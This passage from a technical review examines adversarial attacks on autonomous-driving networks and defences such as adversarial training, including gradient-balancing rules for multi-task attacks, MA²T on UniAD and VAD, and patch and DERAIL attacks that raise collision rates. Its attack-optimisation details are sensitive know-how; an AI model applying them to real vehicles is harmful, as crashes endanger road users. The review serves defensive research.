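False detections fell by only about a third, from 11.8% to 7.5%, and stayed well above the 4.2% that a random object caused in the undefended detector. They occurred in roughly a quarter of the successful attacks before training and in about 70% afterwards. The lower limit in the table also suggests that denoising did little or nothing against them, since adversarial training alone could not have brought the rate below 7.1%.

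### Why false detections remain

Many of the false vehicles appeared far behind the real one. MMF combines its sensors by finding the camera pixel that corresponds to each lidar point and attaching that pixel's image features to the point. Two objects can be adjacent in the image even when one is 50 metres behind the other. If the match is off by a few pixels, a distant lidar point receives features from the object on the roof, and the detector may then report a vehicle at that distance.

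Tu and colleagues identify two causes of such mismatches. First, each feature in a deep network depends on a wide area of the image, so the object influences features beyond its own outline. Second, a lidar scans the scene as it rotates, while the camera captures its image in an instant, so the car may have moved by the time the lidar reaches a given direction.

If a car drives at 10 m/s and the lidar records a point 50 milliseconds before or after the photograph, the car moves half a metre between the two. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side appears 100 pixels from the centre of the image. From half a metre closer, it appears 105 pixels from the centre. That 5-pixel shift corresponds to 30 centimetres at a distance of 60 metres, so background points at that distance could receive the wrong features if they lie within 30 centimetres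 of the line of sight.

Adversarial training makes the detector give less weight to suspicious features, but it does not correct where those features enter the three-dimensional scene. Tu and colleagues conclude that the fusion step must account for geometry, context and the timing of lidar points. They also warn that their training covers one kind of attack and may not help against others. A detector that ignores odd objects on roofs might still fail when a pattern covers the whole image.

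False detections also matter, because a car that brakes hard for a nonexistent vehicle can cause a rear-end collision. Reporting only the share of missed vehicles would make this defence look far more complete than it is.

### Several sensors and several tasks

Recent measurements support the finding that the camera is the weaker sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion designs on object detection and depth estimation, with eight kinds of camera perturbation and three of radar perturbation. Even moderate camera perturbations severely degraded both tasks, while radar perturbations had a smaller effect that depended on the task. The paper recommends that future systems estimate each sensor's reliability and rely less on one that becomes unreliable, but it does not train a network to resist the perturbations.

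Newer driving models have had even less testing against universal perturbations. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), no earlier work had evaluated universal attacks on driving systems built around vision-language models. The paper describes this as a serious gap because someone who places a patch beside a road may not know which model a passing car uses.

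General work on defences has continued, for example with *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), but in the driving studies described above, Mummadi and colleagues protected only segmentation, and Tu and colleagues protected only vehicle detection. The paper that introduced MMF describes it as a multi-task network, but Tu and colleagues attacked, defended and scored only its detections. Their results do not show whether a network trained this way would also estimate depth correctly when the object is in view.

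Universal training could in principle cover several tasks by using a weighted sum of their losses, but the inequality would then limit only that sum. For example, with weights of 0.9 for detection and 0.1 for depth, a worst-case sum of 0.5 still allows a depth loss of 5.

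## Balancing objectives when generating training attacks

Adversarial training protects a network only against the kinds of error that its training attacks cause. An attack on a summed loss may use most of its budget on the task with the largest gradients, so training on it may leave the other tasks with little protection.

A developer could avoid this by attacking each task separately. No joint attack can raise a task's loss above that task's worst case, so a network with a low worst-case loss on every task would also resist joint attacks. But PGD needs several passes through the network for each training step, and separate attacks would multiply that computation by the number of tasks. Searching for one perturbation that challenges every task takes less computation, as long as no task is neglected.

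### Four rules for combining gradients

The simplest rule is to add the losses and follow the gradient of the sum, as most early joint attacks did.

The second rule, min-max, concentrates on the task least affected so far. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) applies it to several kinds of attack, including universal perturbations. For M objectives, its search solves

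max over δ of min over w: [ Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ(δ) + (γ/2) · Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/M)² ],

where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The inner minimisation moves weight to the smallest loss, while the second term keeps the weights from straying too far from equality. With losses of 3 and 1 and γ = 3, the weights are 1/6 and 5/6. Without the second term, the smaller loss would get all the weight. The rule compares loss values directly, so it makes little sense if one loss is in metres and the other is a cross-entropy.

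Gradient balancing rescales the gradients before adding them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, divide each task's gradient by its loss:

direction = Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ / Lᵢ.

This makes the units irrelevant. Measuring a depth error in centimetres instead of metres makes both the loss and its gradient 100 times larger, so the ratio stays the same.

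The fourth rule comes from multi-objective optimisation, which looks for a solution that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. At each step, it picks the non-negative weights, again adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

minimise over w: ‖ Σᵢ wᵢ · ∇Lᵢ ‖².

A small step along this minimum-norm combination raises every loss. If its length is zero, no direction raises them all.

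Suppose two tasks have perpendicular gradients of lengths 10 and 1. To first order, a step raises each loss by the dot product of the step and that loss's gradient, so a step along the plain sum of the gradients raises the two losses in the ratio 100 to 1. The minimum-norm rule gives the larger gradient the weight w that minimises 100w² + (1 − w)², which is w = 1/101. The weights are then about 0.01 and 0.99, and a step along the weighted sum raises both losses equally. The table compares the rules for a step of length 1.

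| Rule | Weights | Rise in first loss | Rise in second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | equal | 9.95 | 0.10 |
| Min-max, second loss far behind | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient balancing, losses of 10 and 1 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| Gradient balancing, equal losses | equal | 9.95 | 0.10 |
| Minimum norm | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Dividing by the loss helps only when the task with the larger gradient also has the larger loss. If the losses are equal and one task is more sensitive to the image, the rule reduces to the plain sum.

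Under a maximum-norm budget, the minimum-norm rule also no longer guarantees an equal increase in both losses, because the attack uses only the sign of each component of the combined gradient. For example, suppose the gradients of the two losses with respect to two pixels are (6, 8) and (0.8, −0.6), which are again perpendicular with lengths 10 and 1. Their minimum-norm combination is about (0.85, −0.51), so the attack raises the first pixel and lowers the second. Moving each pixel by one unit changes the first loss by 6 − 8 = −2 and the second by 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.

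### Objectives that the attack has already achieved

None of these rules accounts for whether a task has already failed. Even if the second task in the example is already producing the wrong output, the minimum-norm rule gives it 99% of the weight. A step of length 1 then raises the first loss by only 0.995, when a step of the same length could have raised it by 10.

Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, correct this by sorting the objectives into achieved and unachieved at every step. For a classifier, an objective is achieved once the label is wrong. They then add a penalty to the minimum-norm problem:

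minimise over w: ‖ Σᵢ wᵢ · ∇Lᵢ ‖² + λ · Ω(w),

Ω(w) = Σ_achieved wᵢ² + (1/u) · (1 − Σ_unachieved wᵢ)²,

where u is the number of unachieved objectives. The first part of Ω pushes the weights of achieved objectives towards zero, and the second pushes the remaining weights towards a total of 1. Achieved objectives keep a little weight because a search that ignored them might undo its own success.

With λ = 100, the value used in most of their experiments, the weights in the example become 0.67 for the unachieved objective and 0.33 for the achieved one. A step of length 1 now raises the first loss by 9.99 and the second by 0.05. But the right λ depends on the scale of the gradients. If both gradients were ten times longer, the same λ would leave 97% of the weight on the achieved objective.

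### Fooling four classifiers with one image

Bui and colleagues first looked for image-specific perturbations that fool four image classifiers at once. The classifiers were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. The "tasks" are four separate networks that do the same job, so the experiment does not test a multi-task network. The table gives the share of images misclassified, including those that a classifier gets wrong without an attack (25.5% for EfficientNet and 11.7% for GoogLeNet).

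| Rule | All four classifiers | Average of the four | EfficientNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.2% | 48.3% | 47.0% | 48.4% |
| Min-max | 35.8% | 51.6% | – | – |
| Minimum norm | 25.2% | 44.8% | 56.1% | 37.1% |
| Task-oriented | 38.0% | 51.1% | 53.4% | 49.3% |

The first column shows how often every task failed on the same image, which UniAda and Liu and colleagues' work on car textures do not report. Compared with equal weights, the task-oriented rule raised the average by less than 3 points but joint failures by almost 10. Most of the improvement came from making the tasks fail on the same images.

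The minimum-norm rule did worse than equal weights. Bui and colleagues trace this to EfficientNet, whose gradient had an average length of 0.98, compared with 4.3 to 7.4 for the other three models. The rule gives shorter gradients more weight, so EfficientNet received more than half of the total. When they attacked four copies of ResNet18, whose gradients had similar lengths, the minimum-norm rule fooled all four on 32.5% of images, equal weights on 28.2%, and the task-oriented rule on 41.0%.

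They conclude that the main difficulty was domination, meaning large differences in gradient length, rather than conflict between gradient directions. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of any two classifiers was between 0.34 and 0.44, so the gradients mostly pointed in compatible directions. Consistent with this, PCGrad, a training method that alters gradients only when they conflict, made almost no difference. The attack fooled all four classifiers on 28.25% of images with PCGrad and 28.21% with equal weights.

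This finding may not hold for driving tasks. Four classifiers that learned the same labels from the same images are likely to be vulnerable to the same changes, but a depth head and a detection head might not be. The solver also caused part of the minimum-norm rule's failure. Starting the solver from other weights raised the rule's joint success rate from 25.2% to as much as 29.5%, and the paper acknowledges that its fast approximate solver can fail when gradient lengths differ greatly.

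The clearest evidence of wasted effort comes from ImageNet. One group of three classifiers included an undefended network that failed on 99.8% of attacked images under every rule. In that group, the task-oriented rule fooled all three classifiers on 49.5% of images, compared with 34.2% for equal weights. In a group without such an easy target, the gap was only 1.2 points. However, knowing which objectives are achieved does not always help, since the gap in the first group shrank to 0.4 points when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label.

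### One perturbation for a small group of images

These rules also apply to universal perturbations if each objective is to fool the same classifier on a different image. Bui and colleagues divided the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into groups of 4 to 20 and computed one perturbation for each group. The table shows the share of images that an adversarially trained ResNet18 misclassified.

| Rule | Groups of 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
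|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 37.5% | 30.3% | 27.4% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Min-max | 50.1% | 33.7% | 20.5% | 15.7% | 14.7% |
| Minimum norm | 43.8% | 35.9% | 31.4% | 28.8% | 26.8% |
| Task-oriented | 48.0% | 39.3% | 35.0% | 31.8% | 30.1% |

Min-max was the best rule for groups of four and by far the worst for groups of 20. ResNet18 misclassifies 13.5% of these images without an attack (its clean error), and the published rates appear to include these mistakes. On two other classifiers, the min-max rate for groups of 20 was also within about a percentage point of the clean error. If the published rates do include clean errors, min-max perturbations had almost no effect for the largest groups.

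A plausible reason is that a larger group is more likely to contain an image that no shared perturbation can cause the model to misclassify. Min-max then concentrates on that image at the expense of the others. The task-oriented rule also favours whatever has not yet failed, so it carries the same risk to a lesser degree. On EfficientNet with groups of 20, it caused 30.4% of images to be misclassified, compared with 33.5% for equal weights.

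The minimum-norm rule did better here than against four classifiers because it gives more weight to short gradients, and the images that resisted the attack tended to have them. In one group of eight images, the three on which the attack succeeded had gradient norms of about 10 to 12, and the five on which it failed had norms of at most 1.3.

These patterns are universal only in a weak sense. Almost none fooled the classifier on every image in its group, and each was scored on the same images used to compute it. Most of UniAda's driving clips contained more images than these groups, but the frames within each clip were far more alike.

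### Training on the balanced attacks

A stronger attack is useful for defence only if training on it produces a more robust network. Bui and colleagues tested this with two ensembles, each averaging the outputs of three classifiers. One uses three MobileNets, and the other combines ResNet18, MobileNet and EfficientNet. The baseline, PGD, attacks the averaged output as if it came from a single network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and, for the mixed ensemble, the share of attacked images that all three members misclassify.

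| Training attack | MobileNets: clean | MobileNets: attacked | Mixed: clean | Mixed: attacked | Mixed: all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 80.4% | 32.8% | 86.5% | 37.4% | 49.0% |
| Min-max | 79.0% | 37.3% | 83.2% | 40.4% | 46.9% |
| Minimum norm | 79.4% | 33.0% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 45.2% |
| Task-oriented | 79.2% | 38.2% | 82.6% | 41.3% | 43.7% |

On the MobileNets, task-oriented training raised accuracy under attack by 5.4 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.2 points. On the mixed ensemble, it gained 4.0 points and lost 3.9, so there it seems to trade clean accuracy for robustness. Task-oriented training beat min-max by only about 0.9 points on either ensemble. The paper gives one result for each combination, and repeated training runs could easily differ by 0.9 points.

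Every ensemble was tested with PGD. In the comparison on four classifiers, PGD fooled all four on 28.2% of images, while the task-oriented attack did so on 38.0%. The figures in the last column are therefore probably too low, and a fairer test would use the strongest joint attack available against each trained ensemble.

Computing time matters too, because training repeats the search for every batch. Against four classifiers, the task-oriented search took about 2 seconds per image, three times as long as the search with equal weights. Bui and colleagues say they did not try to optimise speed.

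### Attacks on networks with several tasks

The experiments described so far combine classifiers or images, but Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020) combined different tasks in *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack*. They trained a generator with a shared encoder and one decoder per task to produce both image-specific and universal perturbations. One target was a network that segments indoor scenes and estimates their depth and surface normals.

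The generator makes a separate universal perturbation for each task, so the tests cover three single-task attacks and no joint attack. The table gives the results for a perturbation budget of 5 on the 0-to-255 scale. Surface-normal error is the average angle between the predicted and true normals.

| Input | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error | Surface-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 18.6 | 0.63 | 33.0° |
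| Universal, separate generators | 5.2 | 1.64 | 69.5° |
| Universal, shared generator | 5.1 | 1.65 | 68.6° |

The shared generator did almost the same damage as three separate generators, but with 0.62 million parameters instead of 1.64 million and in about a third of the running time. That could make it an efficient way to generate training attacks on each task in turn, but Guo, Xu and colleagues leave defences to future work.

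They gave the tasks equal weights but maximised the logarithm of each loss, which they found important for keeping one task from dominating. The gradient of log L is ∇L/L, so this is essentially the balancing rule that Zhang, Liu and colleagues later derived for joint attacks. Dividing by the loss also gradually reduces the influence of a task that is already failing badly, much like a soft version of the loss caps used in universal adversarial training.

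Zhang, Liu and colleagues apply the rule to a single image-specific perturbation that must damage all of a network's tasks. On the same indoor dataset, NYUv2, an attack on the plain sum produced nearly the same pattern of damage as an attack on segmentation alone, which shows that the segmentation gradient dominated. Taking the sign of each task's gradient before adding them did not work well either, because it discards the gradients' sizes.

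The balanced attack was the most effective on seven of eight networks for NYUv2 and six of eight for a small version of Taskonomy. It outperformed the older attacks by up to 80% on undefended networks but by at most 19% on adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training reduced the average relative performance loss under attack from 47–106% to 6–29%. (A loss can exceed 100% because an error can more than double.) Adversarial training can therefore protect several tasks of one network, but these figures don't show how much of the protection comes from balancing the gradients.

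Networks that shared more parameters between tasks were more vulnerable, because an attack on one task transferred more easily to the others. This is further evidence that separate encoders are safer, at least on indoor scenes.

*Robust Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks Using Min-Max Optimization* also applies min-max to multi-task networks. It shifts weight to the least vulnerable task during the search and reports much better results on the task that the attack damages least. With only a few tasks, min-max should be less likely to fail as it did on groups of 20 images, though a single very robust task could still use up most of the perturbation budget.

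### Whether the benefit carries over to driving

Most of this evidence comes from networks designed before 2025 and tested on small photographs and indoor scenes. *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes street scenes from Cityscapes, but its image-specific attack is designed to damage one chosen task and leave the others intact.

UniAda's adaptive weights and Liu and colleagues' aligned gradients made attacks on driving tasks stronger, but neither team trained a network on the resulting perturbations. Module-wise adversarial training adjusts the loss weights of a driving stack's modules. Still, none of the studies compared here shows that training on task-oriented or gradient-balanced attacks protects a driving network better than training on attacks that use a plain sum of the losses.

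Applying the task-oriented rule to driving systems would also require a success threshold for the error in each continuous output, such as steering or distance. The search would largely stop increasing an error once it passed its threshold. If the steering threshold were 3.5°, the network would train mostly on small steering errors and might remain vulnerable to a perturbation that changes the steering by 20°.

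## Adversarial training of full driving stacks: UniAD and VAD

A stack like UniAD trains on separate losses for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy and planning. To train it adversarially, a developer must decide which of these losses the perturbation should raise and how much each should count when the network learns from the result. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* presents MA²T, a method that uses one weighted sum for both purposes. The team applied it to UniAD and to VAD, which represents lanes and other road users as lines and points rather than as a dense grid. The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2024, and in March 2026 its public record still showed one version and no journal publication.

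### Noise at the image and between modules

Ordinary adversarial training changes only the image. MA²T also adds noise to the features that enter each module, so in UniAD it could distort the tracked road users just before the motion module reads them. In the notation used earlier, the training problem is

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ₀, …, δ_K of Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ(θ, x + δ₀, z₁ + δ₁, …, z_K + δ_K) ].

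Here δ₀ is the perturbation of the image x, and δₖ is the noise on zₖ, the features entering module k. Lᵢ is the loss of module i, weighted by wᵢ. The network computes each zₖ from inputs that already contain noise, so disturbances can build up from one module to the next.

The search looks for noise that increases the total loss, not just the loss of the module where the noise enters. Suppose one form of noise on the tracked road users misplaces a parked car behind the self-driving vehicle, which raises the tracking loss by 3 and leaves the planning loss unchanged. Another shifts a pedestrian slightly towards the lane, which raises the tracking loss by 1 and the planning loss by 4. A search based on the tracking loss alone would choose the parked car. With equal weights, the total loss rises by 5 for the pedestrian and 3 for the parked car, so the search chooses the pedestrian and the network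 trains on an error that affects the plan.

This result depends on the weights. If tracking had a weight of 0.9 and planning 0.1, the totals would be 2.7 for the parked car and 1.3 for the pedestrian, so the search would select the parked car instead.

An attacker who alters only the camera image cannot add arbitrary noise between modules. The feature noise represents mistakes that earlier modules might make, and some of it may not correspond to any possible image. Training against it is therefore stricter than defending against camera attacks requires, which may reduce accuracy on clean images. But a network with a low worst-case loss under both kinds of noise would also resist attacks on the image alone, since these are the case where the feature noise is zero.

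The idea came from an attack in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used noise at the modules to disrupt an end-to-end driving model. Several of the same researchers then worked on MA²T. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) uses a milder form of feature noise. Its planner trains with controlled noise on the features of road users and map elements, and learns to remove it with a small extra block. This noise imitates an unstable detector and is not optimised to do the most damage, so it prepares the planner more for typical errors than for the worst ones.

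The MA²T paper includes an ablation on where the noise enters. Such a comparison can easily confound placement with the total amount of noise, because each additional place adds more. If the network with noise everywhere is the most robust, either could be responsible. A control with noise only on the image, at a larger budget, would help separate them.

### Weights that follow each module's progress

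MA²T adjusts the weights wᵢ during training according to how quickly each module's loss has been falling. It uses ratios of recent losses, so the same rule can handle a loss in metres and a cross-entropy. It also keeps a record of earlier changes, and a decay term makes older ones count less.

A simplified rule shows what the record does. Let rᵢ be a module's latest loss divided by the one before, and let its score be

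sᵢ(t) = λ · sᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

with weights proportional to the scores. Suppose the tracking loss has stayed the same for two rounds, giving ratios of 1 and 1, while the planning loss halved in the first round and then stayed the same, giving 0.5 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and scores that start from zero, tracking ends with a score of 1.5 and planning with 1.25, so the weights are about 0.55 and 0.45. With λ = 0, the rule would forget the first round and weight the modules equally. The decay term therefore keeps one noisy round from changing the weights too abruptly.

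In this version, the slower module gets more weight. Inverting the ratio would favour the faster one. The definition matters for reproducing MA²T, but the paper's equation for the loss ratio does not match its pseudocode.

Progress is also an imperfect guide to how much weight a module needs. A loss can stop falling because the module has been neglected, because it is already accurate, or because the attack has strengthened as fast as the network, and the rule computes the same ratio in all three cases. Since the same weights guide both the noise and the learning, a module that loses weight gets weaker training attacks as well as a smaller share of the update.

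In an ablation on the weighting rule, planning errors range over only 8 centimetres, from 1.23 to 1.31 metres. These values do not match the paper's main table, where the full method's error under PGD is 1.72 metres. The ablation may have used a different attack or average, but as published it is weak evidence for how much the adaptive weights contribute to the main result.

### Planning errors on nuScenes

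The main experiments use nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Planning error is the average distance between the waypoints the network plans and those the human driver followed. These offline tests include white-box and black-box attacks, which compute a new perturbation for every input. The table gives errors in metres under two of them, PGD with a maximum-norm budget and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes Auto-PGD.

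| Network and training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, ordinary | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| UniAD, MA²T | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| VAD, ordinary | 0.73 | 0.93 | – |
| VAD, MA²T | 1.08 | 0.89 | – |

MA²T lowered UniAD's error by about 30% under both attacks. The benefit looks larger when counting only the error an attack adds. PGD added 1.35 metres to the ordinary network's error and 0.44 metres to that of the network trained with MA²T, a reduction of two-thirds.

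MA²T raises UniAD's average error on clean images by nearly a fifth, from 1.08 to 1.28 metres. If PGD perturbs a share p of the frames and the rest are clean, the average error in metres is 1.08 + 1.35p for the ordinary UniAD and 1.28 + 0.44p for the trained one. The two are equal at p = 0.22, so by this measure MA²T is worth using only if more than about a fifth of all frames are under attack, which no developer expects. The main reason to use adversarial training is to prevent the rare, large errors that cause crashes, and average error is a poor measure of those.

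For VAD, the same calculation gives 0.73 + 0.20p and 1.08 − 0.19p, which are equal at p = 0.90. Even if every frame were attacked, adversarial training would reduce the error by only 4 centimetres, and it raises the clean error by 48%.

MA²T is not always the best defence on UniAD either. Under FGSM, the best network with plain adversarial training had an error of 1.31 metres, compared with 1.62 for MA²T. The 5 to 10% advantage over other defences reported in the abstract evidently does not hold for every attack. The extra noise and adaptive weights are not needed to get a low error under FGSM, but FGSM is only a one-step search, so this result does not prove that plain training is the better choice.

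### An attack that improves the plan

The adversarially trained VAD had a lower planning error under PGD (0.89 metres) than on clean images (1.08 metres). An attack that maximised planning error would reach at least 1.08 metres, because it could leave the image unchanged. The published figure under PGD is therefore well below VAD's worst-case error.

One possible reason is the attack's objective. If the attack is designed to raise the total loss, a step that raises the tracking loss by 2 and lowers the planning loss by 0.1 still meets that objective. Another possible reason is the training, since a network trained mostly on perturbed images may have adapted to them and become slightly worse on clean ones. If so, adding random noise of the same size should also lower the error. The two figures could also come from different evaluation settings, which rerunning both on the same images would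 rule out.

The paper's text also reports a gain of 0.58 metres for VAD, but its table shows a gain of only 0.04 metres under PGD. A gain of 0.58 metres would reduce the ordinary network's error from 0.93 to 0.35 metres, less than half of VAD's error without any attack.

Planning error, the distance from the human driver's path, is a poor measure of how well a planner uses its cameras. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) tested planners on images from changed camera viewpoints. When the cameras were pitched by +5°, VAD's planning error fell from 0.72 to 0.68 metres, but its collision rate rose from 0.22% to 0.28%. At −10°, the error rose to 1.02 metres and the collision rate to 0.88%.

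The same comparison includes AD-MLP, a small network that plans from the car's own motion and receives no images. Its error was 0.29 metres in every condition, well below VAD's, with a collision rate of 0.19%. In recorded drives, cars mostly continue as they were, so extrapolating the car's motion is enough for a good score. Camera perturbations cannot affect AD-MLP, so it would look like an excellent defence in a table of planning errors under attack, even though it would hit a stopped lorry because it cannot detect one. If adversarial training makes a planner rely less on its cameras and more on its own speed and heading, this may look like robustness when judged by planning error alone.

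*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found a similar gap between offline and closed-loop results. Camera augmentation trains the network on views from altered camera positions. Removing it hardly changed the offline deviation from the recorded path but significantly degraded closed-loop driving. Without it, the car had not learned to recover from its own steering errors, which do not occur when the network is tested on recorded drives.

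### Five search steps and the wrong objective

The PGD attack on UniAD and VAD took five steps. It is unknown how much stronger a longer attack would have been on these networks, but *Off the Rails* measured the effect of taking more steps on a newer planner, GTRS-Aug, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| PGD steps | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 31.7% |
| 10 | 44.3% |
| 50 | 60.8% |

A five-step test would have found about half as many collisions as a 50-step test, 25 instead of 48. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 79 scenes, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference is too large to ignore. On UniAD, AutoAttack raised the error only slightly more than PGD did, which might suggest that five steps were enough. A search with a planning-specific objective would be better evidence, because AutoAttack was built for classifiers and has to be adapted before it can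 attack a trajectory.

The attack's objective matters at least as much as the number of steps. *Off the Rails* compares three attacks with the same budget: one raises the planner's training loss, one distorts the image encoder's features, and the paper's own attack, DERAIL, directly targets dangerous driving. The table gives the share of scenes in which the car is at fault for a collision.

| Planner | No attack | Raise training loss | Distort features | DERAIL |
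|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 29.8% | 16.0% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.7% | 11.2% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 25.8% |

On GTRS-Dense, raising the training loss had almost no effect on collisions, and distorting the features reduced them. VAD's improvement under PGD may be the same phenomenon.

These planners score a fixed set of candidate trajectories and choose the one with the highest score. A perturbation can therefore make the planner choose a dangerous trajectory with only slight damage to the features, while heavy damage may leave the choice unchanged. *Off the Rails* compared each attack's gradient with the gradient of a separate collision loss on two recorded drives. The average cosine similarity was 0.35 and 0.50 for DERAIL. For DP-Attacker, an older attack that raises the training loss of diffusion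 models, it was −0.02 and −0.07, so its search directions were in effect unrelated to collisions.

(DP-Attacker is the earlier attack whose damage the text of *Off the Rails* puts at 16% to 34% of the driving score. Its table gives 44.7% for GTRS-Aug, so the range is too narrow. DERAIL lowered that score by 72.9%.)

This is a problem for MA²T because it computes its training noise from a total loss made up mostly of perception and prediction terms. The total also includes the planning loss, but a network can learn to keep the total low under attack and still be vulnerable to a perturbation that hardly changes the total and sends the car towards a pedestrian. Attacking a network trained with MA²T using an objective like DERAIL's would test this.

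The MA²T paper reports tests against adaptive attacks. The trained network contains no filter or detector that a white-box attacker would need to bypass, but an adaptive attacker can still choose a better objective and search more thoroughly. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence uses only some of these options if it stops after five steps or follows the total loss.

*Off the Rails* does not train a defence but recommends a safety filter between the planner's choice and the car's movement, since none of its four planners checks the chosen trajectory for collisions. UniAD has such a check, but the check relies on the same features as the plan.

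### One pattern in closed loop

The nuScenes attacks in the MA²T paper are image-specific. The closed-loop test in Carla uses a single universal perturbation, the only one in the paper. The paper reports that MA²T made the driving more resilient to both this perturbation and natural image corruption. The size of the effect is hard to establish because VAD's driving score is 26.87 in the text but 35.39 in the table, and a difference of 8.5 points is large enough to change how effective the defence looks.

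Even so, this test addresses reusable perturbations more directly than anything on nuScenes. However, a network that resists one fixed pattern may resist every pattern of that size, or it may only differ from the network for which the attacker computed the pattern. Distinguishing these explanations requires computing a new pattern against the trained network and testing it on other routes.

The nuScenes results cannot fill the gap. The planning error of 1.72 metres does not set an upper limit for universal attacks on UniAD, because it came from a short search that may have missed stronger image-specific attacks. The inequality between shared and separate perturbations also applies to the loss that the search maximises, not to the planning error. A universal pattern can therefore cause a smaller total loss than the image-specific attacks and still push the plan further off course.

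Results from newer planners give some idea of how much damage one reusable pattern can do, though none of these planners has had adversarial training. *Off the Rails* optimised one patch across all its scenes and placed it on surrounding vehicles, covering half of each vehicle's bounding box. The table gives collision rates over a large set of recorded drives.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
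|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The control, a random patch, shows that covering part of a vehicle is mostly harmless. The optimised patch made collisions ten times as common for DiffusionDrive but had little effect on GTRS-DP, the planner most vulnerable to image-specific perturbations. Robustness to one kind of attack was again a poor predictor of robustness to the other.

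All four rates are far below those for DERAIL's image-specific perturbations. *Off the Rails* attributes this to the difficulty of finding one patch that works in many different scenes. The comparison is loose, because a patch may change its few pixels completely while the image-specific perturbation changes the whole front view slightly, and the clean collision rates show that the two tests used different scenes. The patch appeared to have a larger effect on a single recorded drive, where DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. The rates in that test are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests 12 scenes, with two collisions without a patch, three with a random patch and four with the adversarial patch.

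### Adversarial training of driving models since MA²T

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 train driving models against an adversary, but in most of them the adversary controls traffic rather than camera pixels. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) fine-tunes SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive on scenes in which another road user behaves dangerously. It freezes the whole perception stack, turns off the detection, map and motion losses, and trains only layers in the planning head. This makes sense when perception is accurate and the planner has to learn to evade. Against a camera perturbation, it could at most make the planner more cautious with bad features, because the features remain as easy to corrupt as before.

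*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) also trains against hostile traffic. Its trained driver crashed in 18.7% of scenes with ordinary recorded traffic and in 32.3% of scenes controlled by the adversary it trained against. Against adversaries from two other methods, CAT and SAGE, it crashed in 30.0% and 26.7% of scenes. Testing against attacks from other methods is good practice and would also benefit adversarial training on images.

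A second group of papers trains small driving policies by reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from rewards. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) alternates between training the driver and training its adversary, so that the driver does not adapt to one fixed attack. It tests the driver on a single left turn across traffic in the simulator SUMO. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives its adversary the goal of causing collisions over several steps, and it constrains the driver's training so that the perturbations do not pull the policy too far from normal driving. These two changes address weaknesses of MA²T, whose attack objective is only loosely related to crashes and which loses substantial clean accuracy. The 2025 paper reports better robustness to three kinds of perturbation, but such a small policy is a much simpler target than a network like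 UniAD.

*Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, is closer to MA²T in structure. It studies a lane-keeping agent in Carla in which one network detects the lane and a second computes the steering angle from the image and the detected lane. A perturbation can reach the second network through either input. The thesis reports that adversarial training of the steering network made closed-loop driving safer. Because the agent has only two modules and one output, training it doesn't require balancing many losses.

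The methods closest to universal adversarial training were developed for robot arms. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) fine-tunes a robot's image encoder against a patch that it carries over from batch to batch, as Shafahi and colleagues did with a universal pattern. It periodically starts again from a random patch, which could keep the encoder from adapting to one family of patches. The method isn't specific to robot arms, so the encoder of a driving network could be trained in the same way.

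Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, ask whether such training has to be repeated for every task. They take the changes that adversarial training makes to a robot's encoder on some manipulation tasks, average their direction, rescale the result and add it to the encoder of a robot trained for another task. In physical trials with printed patches, the average success rate rose from 20.3% to 45.8%. These tasks are different jobs for a robot arm, not several outputs of one network. If something similar worked for driving, a developer could train the encoder against attacks on one output and reuse the change, but nobody has shown that it would.

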